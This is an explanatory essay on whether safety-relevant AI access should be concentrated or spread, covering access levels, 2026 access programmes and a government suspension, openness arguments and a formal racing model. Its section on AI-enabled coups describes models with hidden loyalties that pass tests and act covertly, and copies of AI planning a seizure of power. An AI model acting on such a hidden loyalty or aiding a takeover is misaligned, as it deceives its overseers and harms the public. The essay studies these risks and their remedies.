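# Should safety-relevant AI access and capabilities be spread across organisations or kept in few hands?

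## What can be shared, with whom, and what is at stake

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American company that trains large AI models, had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Keeping the model to itself would have left other people's software unrepaired, while releasing it to everyone would have helped attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic chose to share it with selected organisations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported that technology and security firms, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, received the model for defensive work under Project Glasswing, while the public did not. Anthropic said the work was urgent because it expected such capabilities to spread before long, possibly to organisations less committed to using them safely.

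Anthropic's decision was one case of a general problem. A safety-relevant capability is a model, tool or skill that changes how well an organisation can prevent, detect or cause serious harm from AI. Examples include a model that finds software flaws and a technique for catching a model that misbehaves. Frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable of their time, usually have such capabilities first. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether these developers should keep them or share them with partners, outside testers, states or even rivals. They disagree partly because "share" covers several different acts.

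### Authority, access and knowledge

A developer can share authority, model access or technical knowledge. Authority is the power to decide whether anyone trains, releases, restricts or shuts down a model. Model access is permission to use or inspect the model. Technical knowledge is knowing how to build models or make them safe. A developer can share any one of these without sharing the others.

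Since 2023, British government testers have had access to AI models but no authority over their release. The AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, said it was "not a regulator" and was not responsible for companies' decisions to release the models it tests. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Narayan (2025) called the testing a voluntary collaboration with developers. Anthropic gave the institute Mythos Preview for safety testing but kept the decision on whether to release it. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for that purpose, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

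Authority can also lie with a body that neither built the model nor runs it, and that body may not need a copy of the model to exercise it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models: Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Mitchell, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, 2026).

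Knowledge can spread while access stays closed. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* points readers to a published account of how Mythos Preview finds, reproduces and patches flaws, and to a document on its evaluation and safety testing. People without access to the model could read both. Sometimes knowledge makes access unnecessary. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google Research published a technique for imitating artistic styles but withheld the code for fear of misuse. Within 11 days, one person had reproduced the technique on a publicly available image model.

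### Levels of access

Access comes in degrees. At the lowest, the recipient sends the model questions or tasks and reads the answers, either in an application or through a programming interface that lets other software send the requests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls this black-box access. It is enough for ordinary use and for many tests, but there are so many possible inputs that a tester can easily miss a rare failure or a hidden trigger. The model stays on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so the developer can end access at once. Willison (2026), a software developer, was running a script that sent a greeting to Fable 5 about once a minute on the evening of the US order. One greeting got a reply and the next got an error message, less than five hours after the government's letter reached Anthropic.

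The next level of access is querying a model with its refusals relaxed. Commercial models decline dangerous requests partly because of their training and partly because separate filters block certain inputs and outputs. A developer can give a recipient a version without the refusal training (a "helpful-only" model) or turn the filters down. Testers can then tell whether the model is unable to do something or is refusing, and security teams can do work that the filters would otherwise block. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports 50 trials in which Anthropic gave the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, multistage hacking exercises under different safeguards. Under the ordinary safeguards, the filters stopped every trial at the first prompt. The model completed 4 trials under the settings for vetted defensive teams. Under the settings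 for vetted teams that stage authorised attacks, it met no blocks and completed 34. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also describes the company's public Fable 5.2 and restricted Mythos 5.2 as one underlying model, with safeguards accounting for the difference between them. The developer can restore the refusals as quickly as it lifted them, but it cannot take back the recipient's knowledge of a software flaw already found.

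Fine-tuning means further training on examples that the recipient chooses. It can fit a model to a specialist task, weaken its refusals or bring out harmful abilities that ordinary questions would not reveal. It can be as widely available as lower levels of access. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of a model that customers could fine-tune through an interface. Researchers disagree about what level of access fine-tuning represents. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class fine-tuning on custom data as "grey-box", or partial, access, while Casper and colleagues allow it only to recipients with nearly full access. As long as the altered model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can shut it down. But the recipient keeps the training examples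 and whatever it learned about getting round the safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues warn that both could help an attacker if they leaked.

A still deeper level of access lets an assessor inspect the model's internals and training records. The internals include activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it works, and gradients, which measure how its output would shift if its settings changed. The records include training data, source code and the developer's own test results. With these, an assessor can search for weaknesses far more efficiently than by guessing at questions, study the mechanism behind a bad behaviour, or trace a fault to the data that caused it. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, may have this level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes such access as highly limited in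 practice, and third-party access in general as dependent on the developer's discretion.

Evaluators can inspect a model without being given a copy of it. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which the recipient can run any process on the model but cannot copy it. Developers can also confine inspection to a secured room or to accounts that expire. These arrangements make access easy to end, but access this deep can also give evaluators knowledge that is harder to take back. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words may be able to work out details of its size and design, and that evaluators who serve several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

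The last level is a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy, whose holder can remove the safety mechanisms, retrain the model and pass it on. A developer gives up this control deliberately when it releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, but it can also lose control by accident. Seger and colleagues recall that Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers and others whom it approved case by case, and that the weights leaked within a week. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management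 Framework* (2026) discusses watermarks and methods for tracing a copy's ancestry, but a determined user can defeat both, and neither allows the developer to recall a copy.

### Possible recipients

The nearest recipient is another team in the same company. It adds people and perhaps a fresh perspective, but it answers to the same management and depends on the same revenue. Sharing the model internally can also be risky when it acts as an agent on the company's systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before wider internal use to check whether the model behaved as intended.

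Partner firms have their own systems to protect and contracts to honour, and they vary considerably. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) outlines three access schemes. The first would give many start-ups and security vendors early access, the second would let many independent researchers use dangerous functions under monitoring, and the third is for a small, trusted group of "keystone defenders". All three would favour defenders, but under the third, far fewer people would need monitoring and far fewer would be looking for flaws.

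Outside evaluators want to find a model's flaws rather than put it to work. They are valuable because they are independent, and the developer's control over their access is the greatest threat to that independence.

Governments are the only recipients that can also compel developers to cooperate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that they hold classified intelligence about threats that companies lack. They may also want a model for attack as well as defence. The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency deploy Mythos for offensive operations. The same article reports that India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, restricted its trials of Mythos to small data sets because using the model meant sending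 sensitive information to servers that the agency did not control. Hosting protects the developer's model but exposes the recipient's data. American agencies now have an easier option, as unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Anthropic has opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector teams in Amazon's separate government cloud.

Competitors differ from other recipients because they can use what they learn to build another frontier model. A method for detecting misbehaviour may make a rival's models safer, but a method for training more efficiently may only help the rival catch up. Anyone sharing with competitors therefore has to consider the exclusivity window, the time between one organisation gaining a capability and others matching it. Some recipients also fall into more than one category. Google, for example, was a partner in Anthropic's scheme and trains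 its own frontier models.

The public is the only recipient that nobody can vet. It includes criminals as well as capable researchers whom no developer thought to invite.

### Resilience, competition and power

Three outcomes matter in judging any of these arrangements. The first is resilience, which Bengio and colleagues define broadly as how well a society can withstand a shock, keep working through it, recover afterwards and adjust so that the next one does less harm. Here, it means that safety survives when one holder of a capability fails, whether through theft, a bad decision or an order to stop. Many organisations had access to Mythos 5 before the June 2026 shutdown, but a single letter to Anthropic ended it for all of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason. The loss was partial, since Anthropic's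 other models kept running, and Mitchell reported that both affected models were restored by early July, Mythos 5 to a group of approved US organisations. Still, having many users is weak evidence of resilience when they all depend on the same supplier.

The second outcome, competitive dynamics, concerns whether developers cut corners to stay ahead, for example by allowing less time for testing. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They do not show that rivalry was the cause, but they observe that short evaluations make release deadlines easier to meet. The test for an arrangement is whether it gives developers less reason to rush or a new lead to defend.

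Concentration of power depends on whether anyone can still inspect the holder's conduct and then refuse, overrule or replace it, and the number of holders does not settle that. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) warns that those who control AI systems may gain unprecedented power, and asks who should wield it. Even a sole developer might answer to a court or a regulator with real powers. Wide access does not by itself create a check, because a million customers who can only send queries have no say over the company that answers them.

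An arrangement can do better on some of the three than on others. Open weights reduce dependence on a few suppliers and let anyone audit a model, but nobody can recall them after a mistake. Selective access through the developer's servers is easy to reverse, so the developer decides who may use the model to defend themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety, rather than all-or-nothing access, but does not settle who would judge that safety.

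Authority over AI and access to it can move in opposite directions. Seger and colleagues observe that a public given a democratic say over AI might vote to restrict a dangerous system to licensed users, which would spread authority widely while keeping access narrow. Conversely, a company that publishes its model's weights on its own initiative gives everyone access through a decision in which nobody else took part. The benefits can be spread separately from both. In Seger and colleagues' example, a few licensed researchers use a risky drug-discovery system and everyone can have the medicines.

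Whether to spread or concentrate access is therefore several choices: what to share, at what level, with whom, and who may end the arrangement. The evidence comes from strategic arguments, formal models, experiments, historical cases, measurements, surveys, and the access programmes and incident reports of 2025 and 2026. Most of it is about one of these choices at a time, and a finding about giving defenders access to a hosted model may not hold for giving the model's weights to a competitor.

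## The strategic arguments for concentrating and for spreading

### The dispute over openness

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and a group of researchers launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) both quote its founding statement as calling for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) lacks the word "safely".

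OpenAI's founders were worried about concentrated power. In an interview quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?*, Musk preferred many AIs to a small number, and Altman wanted AI that everyone could use freely rather than one entity vastly more powerful than any human. Musk also argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, because no individual or small group could then dominate the rest. This defence works only if people can use their AI to stop one another's attacks. If one attacker can do harm that everyone else's AI cannot prevent, giving AI to more people mostly adds possible attackers.

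Safety researchers were split. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought people had good reason to fear concentrating the power to create advanced AI and set its values, but asked which aspects of the research should be open and which closed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest early answer in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separated openness about source code and science from openness about safety techniques, what a project's systems can do, and its goals and governance. He judged each by its effect on two problems: how to build AI that does what its designers intend (the control problem), and how to get the people whom AI makes powerful to use it for the common good (the political problem).

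Bostrom worried most about publishing source code and algorithms. Once laboratories all have the same methods, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. A leader with rivals just behind it cannot easily slow down. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system works. A careful team that takes the time to add it may lose the lead to a careless one, and the more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safeguard. The leader faces a similar problem if the safe version of its system performs worse, for example by running a hundred times slower, because only a developer with a comfortable lead could use that version and stay ahead.

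Close competition also makes a monopoly less likely, as OpenAI's founders hoped. But Bostrom doubted that openness would always spread influence widely. If computing power is the scarce ingredient, open methods leave most of the influence with the existing governments and wealthy firms that can buy computers. If the scarce ingredient is one final insight, open methods help small groups, because any team can add that insight to a shared stock of ideas, and a handful of people could win. Without openness, each team has to make every discovery itself, which gives large teams a more than proportional advantage.

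He saw a further danger in having many holders of advanced AI and no authority able to coordinate them. If it becomes cheap to engineer a microorganism that wrecks the natural environment, but remains very expensive to protect against it, then with enough independent holders someone will eventually release the organism, by accident, as blackmail or in war. He also did not think that many AI systems would necessarily keep one another in check. If developers all build on the same published code, their systems may share a flaw that could make them all fail together.

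Bostrom rated openness about safety techniques highest, calling it "unambiguously good" provided that it does not give away too much else. Developers soon find out whether a system works, but they get much less feedback on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outsiders can correct that bias, and they have less to gain from a fast release. Bostrom thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects. It gives governments and the public time to prepare, and it also lets a government see when to take a project over. In some formal models of racing, knowing rivals' progress makes competitors take more risks.

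A laboratory could publish freely while dangerous systems are far off and stop when they come close, which would keep the early benefits of openness and avoid the later race. But a laboratory that can stop at any time has not guaranteed that it will share the most powerful systems, and that guarantee was one of the main reasons for wanting openness. Bostrom was more hopeful about binding promises to share the benefits, for example through cross-holdings of stock. Such promises would give a developer less reason to rush, because it would expect to gain even if a rival finished first.

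On balance, he thought openness about science and code would be harmful in the late stages if the main aim is to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. Someone who gives priority to people alive today might reach the opposite view, since faster progress would bring cures and wealth within their lifetimes. His argument shows that a close race takes away the leader's option of pausing, but not that a leader with that option would use it. If the leader would not pause, its monopoly does little to benefit the rest of the world.

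### One Western project or several

Bostrom asked what a laboratory should publish. By 2024 some researchers and policymakers were discussing a more drastic step, in which the United States would merge its leading AI developers or close all but one. The aim would be to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, examines how this would affect racing, information security and the concentration of power. For each, it compares the obvious effect of centralising with effects that could cancel it.

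A single Western project would have no domestic rival to race against, but teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Rivalry also gives companies reasons to scrutinise one another's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Hadshar and Davidson call this a race to the top. They claim that it makes the alternative to centralising less bad than it first appears, but not that it outweighs the race to the bottom.

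The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. If the United States put all its computing power into one project, it might speed up early, build a larger lead and so be able to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might centralise in response and shrink the lead. A merged project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where many of the world's chips are made. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it hard to tell the public that the project was stopping for six months.

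Information security looks like the strongest argument for a single project. A single project would have fewer systems to protect, a bigger budget, and probably the help of the US government's best security staff. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that it would also be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks sooner. It might not be easier to guard either, because although some weak points grow with the number of projects, others, such as staff and buildings, grow with total size, and a very large project could have more of them than several small ones combined. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies. They conclude that centralising would probably do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal.

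They see the clearest harm in how a single project would concentrate power. It would hold more resources than any one of several competitors, and fewer people outside it would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. Without competition it would have less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can work more closely with one project than with five. A government could build safeguards into the project, such as letting many companies sell access to its models, limiting its right to lobby or invest in the media, and requiring it to disclose what its systems can do. But the project would sell access only as long as the policy lasted, whereas competing companies have to sell their products to survive.

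They think it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, but lean against it because it would concentrate power. They acknowledge that they could be wrong if only a single project would be secure enough, if regulation would fail to restrain competing companies, or if the danger of losing control of AI outweighs the danger of dictatorship. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which they note is lower than many others' estimates. A reader with a higher estimate could accept every step of their reasoning and still prefer one project.

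They also reject the claim that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two. A developer whose AI speeds up its own research might pull far ahead, but a government could limit that lead by requiring the developer to offer cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power its best model used. Either measure would weaken the leader's monopoly and, by Bostrom's earlier reasoning, reduce its ability to pause.

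Readers who commented on the essay objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Each additional project that reaches a dangerous capability employs more people who could leak it or spy for someone else, and may be badly run enough to produce a dangerous system. This objection is strong when one stolen copy or one careless developer is enough to cause the disaster, but weaker when the danger is a lawful holder abusing its position, because extra projects help protect against that. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that no AI company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level could probably stop organised criminals and disloyal insiders. Protecting either one company or several against a foreign state would have required far better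 security than companies had.

Another commenter thought the essay had overlooked the main benefit of a single project, its slowness. Hadshar and Davidson had counted bureaucracy as a disadvantage because it might shrink the American lead. Someone who believes safety research needs more time would count it as an advantage, so long as no rival elsewhere used the delay to get ahead. Davidson replied that he would rather developers spent time competently on safety than became slower and less competent in general.

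### Nonproliferation and resilience

How many organisations should build frontier AI is a different question from how many people should be able to use it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues for restricting use, by analogy with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Very few people today have the expertise to make a biological weapon or disable a power grid, but a capable AI model could supply it to anyone who has the model. In some fields attack is also much easier than defence, because a pathogen spreads faster than a vaccine and the operators of old infrastructure take years to repair it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that states should keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and criminals. States would track advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear material, developers would protect model weights from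 theft, and models open to the public would have safeguards against misuse.

They oppose one country building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in a single secret programme. They expect rivals to see such a programme as a threat to their survival and to sabotage it. They also support tight limits on who can use dangerous AI, so nonproliferation is not the same policy as centralisation.

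Whether restriction can work depends partly on the supply of chips. Belfield argues that this supply is easier to control than that of nuclear equipment, because many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three suppliers in the world, whereas each item of nuclear equipment that also has civilian uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes that countries should receive the chips only if they regulate frontier AI to an agreed standard. He acknowledges that this assumes the most capable models will continue to need enormous amounts of computing power. If better methods let developers achieve the same results with far fewer chips, or spread the work over many small sites, controlling the chips would give less control over the models.

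Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue against restricting access in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that restriction can last, because every capable state and company would have to keep to it while the cost of reproducing any given model falls. They also consider it dangerous to rely on restriction, because a society that does so has few other defences when someone leaks the weights or gets past the safeguards. Restriction also leaves fewer suppliers, so more hospitals, banks and government offices depend on the same few models. This creates single points of failure, since an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it wherever that model is used.

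Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, with most of the defences outside the model. A model asked to write an email often lacks the information to distinguish honest marketing from the start of a fraud, because the difference depends on who sends the email and why. Email filters and browser warnings can catch the fraud wherever it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor also want defenders to have the best tools. Attackers have had access to automated programs for finding software flaws for years, but Narayanan and Kapoor believe these programs have helped defenders more, because software makers can run them first and fix the flaws they find.

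The two sides disagree on several factual questions, including whether defence can keep up with attack and what the main obstacle to an attack is. The answer to the first probably differs between fields. A software company can fix a flaw and send the repair to its customers within days, although many will be slow to install it, but nobody can repair the human body that way. Software is therefore a poor guide to biology, as nuclear weapons are to software. On the second question, if would-be attackers lack only knowledge, a model can supply it, but if they also need rare materials, laboratory skill and a way of delivering the weapon, governments can still stop them at those points after the model has spread.

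They also disagree about the speed of change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. That would give regulators, insurers and software companies time to adjust. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take seriously the possibility that AI will soon carry out AI research and that capabilities will then jump within months. A society that adapts over decades might not survive such a jump. But sudden progress could make restriction fail suddenly too, if it allowed many developers to reach the same capability at about the same time.

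Restricting access to a model can give defenders time to build resilience. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's selective release of Mythos Preview, makes sense only if both sides are partly right, because it depends on Anthropic being able to withhold the model for a while and on defenders being able to use that time. Its value also depends on how long the exclusivity lasts. If it lasts a few months and repairs take years, the restriction mainly delays the attacks. The suspension of Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed that Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about single points of failure was realistic, but it isn't evidence that releasing the model's weights would have been safer.

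### How exclusive access could enable a coup

People who argue for restriction worry mainly about criminals and terrorists. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry more about people who already hold high office. They start from the fact that nobody can seize or keep control of a country alone. A president who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers to occupy the streets, officials to carry out orders, and engineers to keep communications running. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or change sides. Even dictators have to keep enough of these people content. If AI systems can do this work, the leader no longer needs their consent, which removes one of the oldest checks on power.

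Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. In the simplest, a leader has AI systems built to be loyal to him personally. Governments and armies will want AI that follows orders. If they build it to obey the head of the institution even when the orders are unlawful, each system that replaces a soldier or official removes someone who might have refused. A leader could begin doing this openly and justify it as a way to improve efficiency.

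Hidden loyalties are harder to detect. A developer, or a few of its staff, could train a model to serve their interests while it appears to serve everyone. The model might pass every ordinary test, be deployed in government and military systems, and act on its hidden loyalty only when an opportunity arose. It might also help train its successors and pass the loyalty on. Since many institutions buy from the same few developers, a small group could gain influence over all those institutions at once.

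Exclusive access is the third danger. Suppose AI systems become better than the best human experts at strategy, hacking, weapons design and persuasion, and one company has them some months before anyone else. The people who control its computers could set huge numbers of copies to work on a plan to take power, and no one outside would have comparable help to notice or resist it. A head of state could do something similar by taking control of a leading project. The danger comes from the gap in capability between those who have the systems and those who would have to stop them, so it grows the longer access stays exclusive.

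Under the proposed remedies, developers would train their models to refuse to help anyone, including the developer's own executives, seize power unlawfully. Governments would require military AI to put the law above a commander's orders. Outside inspectors would be able to examine models and training records for hidden loyalties. Several parties, including other branches of government and independent experts, would have access to the most powerful systems, so that no one group has exclusive access. Most of these measures require giving a few accountable institutions deep access and real authority, which is very different from giving every citizen the model weights.

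Hadshar and Davidson had earlier expressed doubts about a single Western project for the same reason. Such a project would have no domestic competitor with similar systems, no commercial need to sell its best model, and fewer outside experts able to find a hidden loyalty. Secrecy would make this worse. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman was not told about it while he was vice president. Competition doesn't fully solve the problem, because a chief executive in a fierce race can use it as an excuse to skip the checks that would have exposed a hidden loyalty, and a few companies can collude.

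One objection to wide access is that it also arms small groups. A model that helps a legislature recognise a coup attempt might help a terrorist cell make a pathogen, so Bostrom's case of the cheap microorganism fully applies. The risk of a coup depends on how far the best-equipped group is ahead of those who would resist it, so giving the same systems to a few more institutions can reduce that risk. But each additional holder can increase the risk of a mass attack, which depends on what the most reckless holder can do. Giving access to courts, opposition parties, rival developers and allied governments might make a coup less likely without putting dangerous tools in the hands of the public.

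That answer has limits. Each new institution is another place from which someone can steal the model, and someone has to choose the institutions. If the president or the developer's chief executive chooses them, the people meant to act as a check will owe their access to the person they are checking. Access alone may also not be enough, because a parliamentary committee with a thousand queries a day can do far less than a company running a million copies of the same model. And if one capability could be used for both a coup and an attack, as automated hacking may be, there may be no set of holders large enough to prevent the first and small enough to prevent the second.

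The argument also depends on AI becoming reliable enough to replace soldiers and officials before institutions adopt rules about whom it obeys. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not need to show that this is likely, because a permanent dictatorship would be bad enough to justify precautions even at low odds. But supporters of nonproliferation can say the same about an engineered pandemic, so appealing to a small chance of enormous harm does not show which side is right.

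### Designs between one holder and many

Several proposals try to get the security of a single project without giving it as much power. In one of Hadshar and Davidson's designs, a central project only trains the most capable models and tests them for safety. It then passes models nearly as capable as its best to many private companies, which adapt them and compete to sell access. Customers would have a choice of suppliers, and no company would need to race to train the next model. The central project could still favour one seller or keep the best model for itself, so the design depends on an effective rule requiring it to share. Hadshar and Davidson also describe the reverse, which spreads development across several companies but requires them to get a central body's approval before building a significantly more capable model.

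Under Bostrom's 2025 plan, AGI companies would remain private businesses regulated by government, and investors worldwide could buy their shares, including citizens and governments of rival states. He argues that foreigners who own part of an American company have less reason to race against it or sabotage it, and that rich and influential shareholders would oppose a government that tried to seize it. He adds that property law is older and more trusted than any institution governments might invent for AI. The plan works with one company or several, and he favours neither. Several companies would limit each other's power, but if one refused to sell a harmful product, another might sell it instead.

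He uses a rough calculation to support the claim that this would be fairer than nationalisation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If the US government owned the only project and every American had an equal stake, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96, because 95.8 per cent of humanity would have nothing. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for existing share ownership. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and the calculation treats a stake as if it were influence. In his own illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and could go to the founders, while the shares open to everyone carry one vote each. A Kenyan teacher with a few ordinary shares would profit from the company's success but would have no power to stop its chief executive's decisions.

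Joint projects between governments would share control more directly. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together with private companies, at heavily guarded sites. He expects this to be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or one large technology company. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill develops a similar idea in far more detail. He models it on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium in which member countries held shares and voted according to their investment.

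His proposed founding members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision but could not pass one alone.

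MacAskill also wants physical protection against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of any founding country could shut down any of the data centres with a built-in switch. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted weights, if that is technically feasible. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would get a share of the equity and cheap, restricted access. Those that refused would be excluded from AI trade. Without China, the project could provoke the race it is meant to prevent. The shutdown switches are also only useful if the host country cannot remove them.

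MacAskill tentatively favours the plan. His main doubts are that nothing like it has governed such a technology before, that committees might decide badly or slowly, and that it would concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. Bostrom is more sceptical of international projects, because staff from many countries would make secrets harder to keep and a joint project would not remove anyone's reason to run a separate one. MacAskill's ban on outside training is meant to prevent separate projects, but it requires agreement between major powers, which is the hardest kind to get.

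### What argument alone cannot settle

Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single Western project because it would concentrate power. MacAskill shares that fear but leans towards a single international project because it would restrain the United States and leave time to slow down. The three agree on most of the effects and disagree mainly about how large they are. Arguments of this kind can show that competition makes pausing harder and also exposes misconduct, but not which effect is bigger.

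The largest gap concerns how the leader would behave. The case for concentration depends on a developer or government using its lead to be careful, even at great sacrifice and while rivals catch up. If leaders usually use their lead to get further ahead, concentration brings the risks of monopoly without the promised pause. The case for spreading depends on the additional holders acting independently. If they buy the same models, copy the same methods and answer to the same government, ten holders may provide only one real check. Both assumptions concern how organisations behave under pressure, and people can test them against past cases, experiments and the record of companies that already hold such systems.

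## Formal models of competing developers

A formal model can show when caution would be in a developer's interest, but not whether a real developer would use its lead to be careful. The modeller specifies what each developer wants and what it can choose, then works out which choices follow. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, and later modellers have reversed some of the best-known conclusions by changing one or two assumptions.

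### Racing to the precipice

Most of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

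A working AI is worth 1 to the team that wins, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a rival whose AI works gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams do not care who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e is 1. The number μ sets how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution, so the race is usually decided by skill when μ is 10 and by carelessness when μ is 0.1.

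In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Since all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

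Suppose one team now lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), because the rival's AI would also work with probability s. The difference is se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost falls only in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. In those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal:

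se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(ne).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. In the model, extra teams are dangerous because the gain from cutting corners on safety is the same however many rivals a team has, but a team with many rivals will probably lose, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of an AI it will probably never finish.

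With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Giving teams a stake in one another's success can offset the risk from extra teams. If e falls to 0.4, a losing team keeps 60 per cent of the value of success, and five teams choose 1/(5 × 0.4) = 0.5, the same safety level as two teams at e = 1. At e = 0.2, the five teams take every precaution. Bostrom later proposed that developers hold one another's stock, which would lower e without removing any team.

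These results depend on several assumptions, including that one winner takes everything. If several companies can sell similar systems at once, a company loses less by coming second and has less reason to take risks. The models also assume that a disaster harms every team equally, which gives even bitter rivals some reason for caution. A team that expected to escape the harm would take more risks.

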